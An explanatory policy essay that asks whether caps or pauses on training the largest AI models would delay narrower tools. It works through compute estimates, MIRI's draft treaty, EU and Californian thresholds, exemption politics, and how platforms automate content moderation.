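# Whether restricting the training of the largest AI models would delay narrower AI applications

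## What would be restricted, and why might narrower tools be affected?

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and legislators have proposed rules to halt or limit the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most fear that developers will lose control of these models or that people will misuse them. Critics often object that the rules would also hold back useful tools that do a single job, such as software that finds abusive posts on a social network, reads a medical scan or predicts the shape of a protein. Whether they would depends largely on how much developers rely on the largest models to make such tools.

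### How developers make a specialised tool

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as a label or a reply. A training program sets these parameters by running examples through the network, scoring the results, and adjusting the parameters slightly to improve the score, repeating this a huge number of times. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes narrow AI, which a developer trains for one task or a small family of tasks, from general-purpose AI, which can do many things it wasn't specifically trained to do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is an example of narrow AI, while the models behind ChatGPT are general-purpose.

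Some specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, are trained separately on data from one field. Many others now start from a general model. A developer first trains a base model on a broad mass of text and often images, which is the expensive part. The same developer or another company then adapts it. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples for one task. A cheaper way is prompting, which means writing instructions to accompany each input. The company then runs the tool on real material, which is called inference. A social network that wanted to catch harassment could fine-tune a base model on ten thousand posts that its staff had already judged, then run the result on every new post.

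The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Aguirre puts models of the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, as of early 2025, at about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, a training run of this size would take them around a billion years.

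Fine-tuning is minute by comparison. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model trains on. Suppose the social network picks a model with 8 billion parameters, and its ten thousand posts average 200 tokens each. One pass over those 2 million tokens costs about 10^17 FLOP, some 200 million times less than GPT-4 took. A rule aimed at the largest training runs would come nowhere near this one. The fine-tuned tool does, however, owe most of its grasp of language to a base model that somebody had to train first, and the dispute is largely about that debt.

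Base models vary widely in size. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and usually among those trained with the most compute. Small models, with up to about 40 billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its parameters. Anyone can then download, run and fine-tune it, and a later rule on training would not affect copies already downloaded.

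Training a base model and adapting it are harder to separate than this account suggests. Developers refine frontier models heavily after the main training run, a stage called "post-training". heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, describes this stage as a growing source of improvement. A regulator who counted only the main run would therefore miss some of the training that makes a model capable.

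### Pauses and caps

A pause halts the training of models beyond a stated size or capability, for a fixed or open-ended time. A cap forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute.

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It said it did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and urged developers to spend the time making existing systems more accurate and reliable. Critics asked how anyone would know that an unbuilt model was more powerful than GPT-4. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter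 Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested using training compute as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which would make it a temporary cap on compute.

Later proposals mostly dropped the end date or set it many years away. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. Aguirre's March 2025 essay proposes capping the computing used to run models as well as to train them, with security features built into chips to help enforce both limits. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until 2040. One of its researchers, Lifland (2026), argues in *Reacting to Dario's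 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. According to Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A program that only predicts protein structures would not meet the first criterion, however accurate it became. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and review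 procedures running, but the summary neither defines "advanced" nor exempts specialised tools. Violations could bring prison terms of up to 20 years, so a cautious company might hold off on developing a specialised tool if it could not tell whether the pause applied.

### The objection and the replies

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings Institution commentary written in reply to the open letter, lists drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling, weather forecasting and education among the fields that AI will benefit. It concludes that a government halt would have the "inevitable result" of delaying access to those benefits, with particular harm where language models could improve schooling or give more people legal help. It also warns that companies would find it hard to plan hiring, research spending and products because nobody would know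 what came after the six months.

Brookings's argument does not justify the word "inevitable." A halt to training models above GPT-4 would delay better weather forecasts only if those forecasts would have depended, directly or indirectly, on such a model. Legal help and tutoring are better examples because both run on general language models and plausibly improve as those models do. Even there, much of the benefit might have come from using GPT-4 itself.

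People who favoured restrictions, or at least took the danger seriously, tended to assume that narrower work would continue. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. The participants disagreed about whether a pause could work and whether it would help, but they agreed more about its scope. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, while smaller models and novel uses would either proceed freely or face a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One participant, David Manheim, wanted such an agency to "fast-track" small models and trivial new applications of existing ones.

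That agreement was about what a rule should permit, and it doesn't show that permitted tools would arrive on time. An FDA for AI could itself be slow. The blog's author, who has some sympathy for regulation here, thinks drug approval is so expensive that few new medicines get through each year. Another participant, Nora Belrose, expected laboratories to exploit loopholes, for example by building models that use fewer parameters more efficiently. She thought this would distort research in ways that are hard to predict.

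Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes the objection to the newer proposals in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026). He argues that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families, and that a ban would give up much of this on the basis of predictions. ITIF's earlier *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) pointed to breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research that today's systems are already producing. A rule on future training leaves those systems in place, so these breakthroughs count against a ban only if the next ones will require bigger models than the last ones did.

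Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, denies that premise for most purposes. Alongside hard caps, his essay calls for "Tool AI", controllable systems that could transform medicine, science and education without combining great autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, a developer can construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 2026), he again urged governments to stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems and steer development toward controllable tools.

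This reply depends heavily on what counts as "well-defined". There can be a clear right answer when spotting a tumour on a scan, but often not when deciding whether a joke is harassment. Aguirre's definition of Tool AI also includes general-purpose AI at a human-competitive level, so not all of these tools are as narrow as a chess program. Castro and Aguirre both want the medical tools, but they disagree about how capable the tools' underlying general model must be and whether a cap would sit above or below that level.

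Other supporters of restriction accept that some useful work would slow down. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, counts "unintended slowing" among the likely results of badly drawn rules and considers the stakes minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. The size of the delay hardly affects the decision for someone with that view, though it matters a good deal to anyone less certain of the danger.

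### What counts as delay

Delay is a comparison between two histories, only one of which will happen. Fix a task and a quality q, say a moderation tool that catches nine in ten harassing posts while wrongly flagging few others. Let T₀(q) be the date on which such a tool would arrive without the restriction and T₁(q) the date on which it arrives with it. The delay is

D(q) = T₁(q) − T₀(q).

How long a restriction would delay a narrower tool depends on the quality required of that tool. If an existing small model can already reach that quality, there is no delay, however long the restriction lasts. A version of the same tool that must meet a much higher standard might be delayed by years.

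The length of a pause also doesn't determine the length of the delay it causes. One reason a six-month pause was poorly received in the 2023 debate was a widespread belief that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed nothing. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had put off the main training of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their model covers a voluntary delay by one company and its effect on frontier capabilities rather than specialised tools, but it shows that the setback can be much shorter than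 the pause. A delay can also last longer than the planned pause. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, cited supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent.

Delaying a new tool is also different from taking away one that people already use. A ban on new training runs would leave existing models in place, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that its pause did not extend to systems already on the market. Governments need other powers to take away working models. The computer scientist Emma Pierson describes such a case in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely for a time. Researchers who had begun to rely on it lost access. Unlike a cap on training alone, a cap on running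 models, of the kind Aguirre proposes, could in principle have a similar effect.

If restrictions delayed a life-saving tool, the people it would have saved during the delay would die. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Tristan Harris describes an argument for speed that he doubts. Its supporters say that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and that every slowdown leaves an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. Pierson, who carries a mutation that brings a high risk of cancer, nonetheless hopes for slower AI. Cancer data are finite, clinical trials take time, and Pierson thinks researchers have yet to make full use of AlphaFold or of programs that match radiologists at many kinds of image analysis. Where trials or hospital adoption are the bottleneck, getting a better model sooner may not bring a treatment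 forward by much.

### Four routes to a delay

A restriction on the largest models could delay a narrower tool in four ways, and several of them may apply to the same tool.

1. The rule forbids the tool's own training run. A company that wanted to train a protein model from scratch with more compute than the cap allowed would have to shrink it, wait, or seek an exemption like the one for narrow medical purposes in the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *Summary* describes.

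2. The tool needs an ability that only larger future models will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that superhuman AI could reduce cancer mortality by 95 percent, and a treatment-design system that depended on such an AI could not arrive before it.

3. Developers build the tool with the help of larger models, so weaker helpers mean slower or poorer work. Pierson's doctoral students used to write their own code to analyse medical data and now describe what they want in plain English; a social network might similarly have a large model label the posts on which it trains a small one.

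4. Money, chips, staff and research methods become scarcer for everyone. A halt to new data centres, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in the bill behind *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, could raise the price of computing for a hospital as well as for a chatbot company. Frontier developers also pay for specialised work themselves: Anthropic bought the drug-discovery startup Coefficient Bio, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), and might buy fewer such firms if a pause cut its income, although a pause could also push money and people toward narrower tools and speed them up.

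## Which narrower tools would a compute cap catch directly?

A compute cap catches a tool directly when training it takes more compute than the cap allows. Few specialised tools need that much, because their makers usually train a small network from scratch or fine-tune a base model that someone else has already trained. New base models and a handful of the largest science models are more likely to be caught. How many a cap would stop depends on the limit governments set, and the limits under discussion differ by a factor of a thousand.

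### Estimating a run's compute

The rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers this formula along with worked examples. For a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the sum is

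6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Another model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than for the previous model, which has more than six times as many parameters. A compute cap therefore limits the combination of model size and training data, so a developer near the limit can train a larger model by using less data, or the reverse.

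The formula suits "dense" language models, which use every parameter on every token. For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters in use. The formula fails for networks that apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of a map or a molecule, as many science models do. The Commission's other method avoids this problem by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Training one image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. If they ran at half that speed, the total was about 10^23 FLOP.

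### MIRI's draft agreement

One of the strictest detailed proposals comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare this with other proposals, which would ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

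Before a developer in the middle band could start training, its government would have to report the run to the treaty's technical agency and provide all the training code, supervised access to all the data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. During training, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and could order a pause if it found worrying abilities.

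These runs could also use only techniques on an approved list, such as particular network designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data. MIRI explains in a separate post on the thresholds that developers could keep using methods that predate the agreement, but inspectors would flag anything newer as a sign of forbidden research. That could hurt narrow tools, since some of the best, including AlphaFold, owe much to a new network design. A laboratory with a new design for predicting storms could test it freely below 10^22 FLOP, but could not scale it up until the agency added it to the list.

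The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in AI chips. It explicitly permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. A team could study better ways to detect harassment, but not a general method for making all language models far cheaper to train, even if it wanted the method only for harassment detection. Over several years, the research restrictions would affect how fast small models improve.

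#### Further training of existing models

Article IV sets a separate, lower limit on "post-training", which includes any new training of a model that existed before the treaty, whether by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It would ban runs above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so according to the draft, governments cannot stop people using them but can stop anyone rebuilding them on a large scale.

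This leaves makers of ordinary tools plenty of room. A company could fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter model on about 185 billion tokens, or more than 900 million posts of 200 tokens each, before reaching even the 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval. Larger models reach it with fewer tokens. A hospital group training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of medical text would use about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval from both countries' inspectors.

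#### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban below the compute used to train models they do not consider dangerous, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Their main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. They would rather limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. MIRI's post compares this to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

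MIRI also expects training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the estimated rate, if a treaty took effect in two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. MIRI adds that current frontier models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own.

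These reasons all concern general-purpose models, and none suggests that a weather model of the same size is dangerous. The draft catches such a model because inspectors can measure compute in advance but not danger. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table" and calls its numbers a best guess. It also concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad, and that it should not apply to things like spellcheckers and image recognition.

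### The thresholds in European and Californian law

Two laws already use compute thresholds, but neither caps training. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

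The Commission's guidelines treat narrow tools differently than MIRI's draft does. Even a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall outside the general-purpose rules if it can do only its own task well, with examples including transcribing speech, playing chess and predicting the weather. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

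According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, the EU's AI Office gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers who break the EU's rules, and can even require them to take a model off the market. A moderation company that depended on such a model could lose it. But this would be a penalty for breaking the rules, and a developer who followed them could train a model of any size.

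California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), says this total includes later fine-tuning and that a model must also be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A protein model would therefore not qualify, however much compute it took. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

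Either threshold could change. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Regulators who fear engineered viruses may not consider a narrow biology model safe, and there is precedent for treating a narrow field more strictly than general AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23.

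### Which models could developers train again?

The moderation tool CoPE is built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google with about 9 billion parameters. Google trained the model on about 8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would add about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the original training compute.

For the science models, two of the training compute figures are estimated from hardware and training time, and the third comes from the developer. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores for about eleven days. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and even at full speed it would have taken less than 10^22. On the same assumption, GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model that trained for about four weeks on 32 newer chips, took about 10^22 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reported about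 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of its protein model, ESM3.

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. BioAtlas' *AIDO Cell 1.0* reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. If each letter counts as a token, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The text classifier in the table is an invented example with 100 million parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

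| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on 100 million tokens | 5 × 10^18 | Free | No new duties |
| Small text classifier | 6 × 10^19 | Free | No model duties |
| AlphaFold 2 | 4 × 10^21 | Free | No model duties |
| GraphCast | 1 × 10^22 | On the line for approval | No model duties |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 × 10^23 | Needs approval | General-purpose duties |
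| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption | Probably no model duties |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption | Probably no model duties |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Banned | General-purpose duties |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Banned | Systemic-risk duties |

If governments banned training above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, developers could still train every model in the table except GPT-4. A ban above California's threshold of 10^26 would allow all of them. Only a limit near MIRI's would stop any of the specialised models.

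Content moderation would fare well even under that limit. Gemma 2 9B is already available for anyone to download, and a company could fine-tune it on 100 million tokens nearly 2,000 times before the total reached 10^22 FLOP. Google could train a successor of the same size on about twice as much text, if the inspectors agreed. But training a 40-billion-parameter model on the same 8 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 9B would take 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the limit, even though the finished model could run on a single graphics card. The direct effect on moderation would therefore be a lack of newer and larger base models to fine-tune, and how much that matters depends on whether moderation needs them.

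Biology is more exposed, but only its largest models are. Most of the 1,196 recent models in Epoch AI's biology database, which also includes some frontier language models, have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The few with known training compute used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. About one in five models is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, most often ESM-2, an older relative of ESM3, and that kind of work could mostly continue under MIRI's draft. Epoch AI also finds that the top protein language models (the family that includes ESM3) use about ten times as much compute as specialised predictors such as AlphaFold.

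The makers of the largest biology models could try to stay under the limit. ESM3 would have to use about a tenth less training compute, and Evo 2 a little over half less. Epoch AI thinks such cuts might do little harm, since the availability and quality of data seem to limit biology models more than compute does. But the hosts of the podcast Latent Space, introducing a 2026 interview with ESM's lead scientist, Alex Rives, write that the abilities of these models grow predictably with compute. Both claims can be true if more compute helps but good data would help more. Under MIRI's draft, the designers of a successor to Evo 2 would have to seek gains from better data or ask for an exemption.

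Developers could not simply train without permission, because the draft assumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A biology laboratory that retrained Evo 2 without permission would be suspected of this. The limit would also affect organisations much smaller than the giant companies. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, while Epoch AI puts it in the high millions. A well-funded institute could afford either sum, and universities produce most of the publicly known biology models.

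### Pausing only AI that improves AI

A government that mainly feared AI systems building better AI systems could restrict training for that work instead of capping model size. Developers could then train models of any size for biology, mathematics or weather forecasting, but could not train models to do AI research, design AI chips or carry out long independent projects of the kind that might help a system take control.

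The rule assumes that a model becomes good mostly at what its training data and practice tasks cover. If so, a company could leave AI research out of a model's training and still make it excellent at chemistry. ESM3, Evo 2 and biology models a hundred times larger would all be legal. The large AI companies would also have less reason to cheat, because they could keep selling powerful products in every other field, whereas a low cap would threaten their whole business.

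A ban on particular abilities would be much harder to enforce than a compute cap. Inspectors policing a cap need to know how many chips a developer has and how long it runs them, but to police a ban they would need to know what goes into every large training run, and they would have to keep checking. Whether a run broke the ban would often be open to argument, because nearly all general language models learn to write code, and a large part of AI research consists of writing code. A laboratory could also claim that practice in machine learning makes its model better at biology. It might be right, but it would still end up with a model that can improve AI.

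If large training runs were legal in most fields, inspectors would also lose their best fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that when inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, shutting it down completely remains reliable. That works under a cap because a very large training run is itself a violation. If most fields were exempt, shutting down every data centre they were unsure about would also stop a lot of permitted science.

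However, a low cap has its own enforcement problems. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres with around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips but may miss smaller ones. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a secret project with 1,000 of them could reach it in about twelve days. A cap at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be easier to police and would spare nearly all of today's narrow tools. The targeted pause has the greatest advantage for future science models whose training would exceed such a cap.

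The two approaches can also be combined, and MIRI's draft already does this to some extent. Its research limits depend on the subject of the work, so inspectors would still face some of the same arguments about where AI research ends and an application begins.

### Would exemptions work?

MIRI's draft lets the technical agency exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exemption could permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. On paper this would allow Evo 2's training, but in practice that would depend on who grants exemptions, how quickly they act, and whether they can tell a medical model from a general one.

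Politics could interfere with the decision. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any of the agency's decisions. China could therefore block an American company from training a large drug-discovery model, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company. Both countries see biotechnology as a field in which they compete. An earlier draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, required a two-thirds vote of the council, which would have made it harder for one country to block an exemption if the council had more members.

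The earlier version also let a developer seeking ordinary approval in the middle band go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period any number of times. The later draft requires written approval from both inspectors and sets no deadline. For a training run the size of Gemma 2 9B's, even a one-month wait for approval would be the longest part of the process, because the training would take about five days on 1,000 H100 chips at MIRI's assumed speed.

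No one knows how long approval would take, since no such agency exists. American law gives some reason to expect a slow start. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how the United States could license AI models, describes several layers of review a new agency would face. For example, before it could put the same questions to ten or more developers, it would have to write a justification with estimates of time and cost and get approval from the White House budget office. The study concludes that Congress would have to exempt the agency from some of these rules. The treaty's middle band could also produce many applications for approval. In the Commission's examples, even language models with around a billion parameters now take about 10^23 FLOP to train, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval.

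Applicants would also have to show the agency all of their training data. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data and promises protection for health records and trade secrets. Even so, a hospital might hesitate to show foreign officials its patients' files, as might a social network with its users' private messages.

The agency could judge some applications much more easily than others. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences and AlphaFold from protein data, and neither can hold a conversation or plan a project. An inspector could see this from the data and code before training began. A medical language model would be harder to judge because it needs a broad command of language and considerable general knowledge to read a doctor's notes, answer questions about them and explain its reasoning. A developer could train what is really a general model, include a lot of medical text, and apply for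 the medical exemption in good faith.

The Commission's approach to narrow models would not solve this. It depends on whether a model can competently do only a small set of tasks, which is determined by testing the finished model. MIRI argues for compute limits because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it. The agency could test copies of the model partway through training and stop the run if it turned out to be too general, but by then the developer would have spent much of the money. Companies might therefore avoid the projects that the exemption is meant to protect.

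People could also modify a model after it is approved. Suppose the agency exempts a medical language model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer publishes its weights. Anyone could then use up to 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune it for other purposes without approval. To prevent that, the agency would probably have to forbid the developer from publishing the weights, which would keep small hospitals and university researchers from adapting the model themselves.

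The draft's named exemptions do not include moderation. A company that wanted to train a new base model above the limit to judge posts would have to apply under "other activities". Its case would be even harder to make than the medical one, because a model that can follow jokes, slang and political arguments in dozens of languages would look to any inspector very much like a general-purpose model.

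## How does automated content moderation work, and what limits it?

The harm to content moderation from not having newer and larger base models would depend on what platforms use them for. Large platforms combine language models with databases of known files, simpler classifiers and human reviewers, and many failures start in those other parts of the system.

### A post's path through the system

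When a user posts a photograph with a caption, the platform first checks whether the photograph matches a file that moderators have already banned. Software reduces it to a short identifying code, called a hash, and looks for that code in a database of banned files. This takes very little computation and works well for material that people share repeatedly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts over 2 million reports of shared or re-shared images and videos of child sexual abuse from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025.

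If the photograph is new, it goes to classifiers, which are small models that score it for categories such as nudity or gore. The platform acts when a score passes a threshold. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes a log of its moderation decisions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses that log to audit a year of decisions. Bluesky sends images to Hive, a commercial service whose classifier scores them for more than a hundred visual categories. Under rules it published in 2024, Bluesky puts a warning over a post if the self-harm score is 0.96 or higher. Half of all pornographic posts that received a label had it within 5.5 seconds.

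As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a classifier of this kind infers the platform's rules from thousands of posts that people have labelled, without access to the written policy. When the policy changes, people have to label new examples and retrain the classifier. Some companies therefore add a slower stage, in which a language model reads the policy and the post and judges whether the post complies. In OpenAI's own products, small classifiers pick out material on topics such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then checks it against the policy. In some recent product launches, this kind of checking used as much as 16 percent of total compute.

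People review doubtful cases and many of the posts that users report, which takes much longer than automated moderation. Bluesky's moderators apply the labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance by hand, and the median delay for each label was between 8 and 13 days. Moderators cannot read everything, so they mostly miss abuse that nobody reports. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues found 17 that called for a hand-applied label, and Bluesky had labelled none of them.

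Users can appeal moderation decisions. At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against losing an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). People also write the policies and decide when to inform the police.

Meta is giving much of the other human work to language models. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* described how the company began by using them to take some posts out of human review queues. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) later reported that Meta would cut back on contractors. By mid-2026, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly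 relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations. But some of its employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down harmless posts, and that some review teams have shrunk to half their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be accurate, because a system can do better on average and still fail on the hardest cases. Users will find those failures harder to correct when fewer people handle appeals.

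Meta's choice of models somewhat supports the objection that moderation needs frontier AI. The company had been using Google's Gemini for this work and has told staff to switch to its own general-purpose model, Muse Spark. A halt to new training would leave both existing models available but could deprive Meta of their successors.

Cheap checks come first because of what the expensive ones cost. If the fast check costs c₁ per post, the slow one costs c₂, and the fast check passes on a share s of all posts, the average cost per post is

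c₁ + s × c₂.

If the first model passes on a small enough share of content, a platform can afford a second model that is hundreds of times more expensive to run. *Filter-And-Refine*, a paper by TikTok engineers (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), describes a system in which a cheap program compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones and drops 97.5 percent of the new videos from further review. A language model with 7 billion parameters judges the rest. This cut the computing cost by more than 97 percent compared with running the language model on every video.

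The system misses harmful videos unlike anything in the bank, because the first check never sends them to the better, 7-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues measured the language model's accuracy only on videos the first check had sent to it, so their scores leave out these misses. A much larger language model would not receive these videos either.

### Why rare violations cause so many false alarms

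Two numbers describe how well a moderation tool works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the tool flags. Researchers often combine them in a single score called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant cases.

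A hypothetical platform gets 1 million posts a day, of which 1,000 break the rules. The platform's classifier catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless posts.

| | Breaks the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Recall is 90 percent, but only 900 of the 10,890 flagged posts break the rules, so precision is about 8 percent and F1 is 0.15. If half of all posts broke the rules, the same classifier would have a precision of 99 percent, so a test set with equal numbers of good and bad posts can make a tool look far more precise than it will be in use. To reach 90 percent precision on this platform without catching fewer violations, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless posts.

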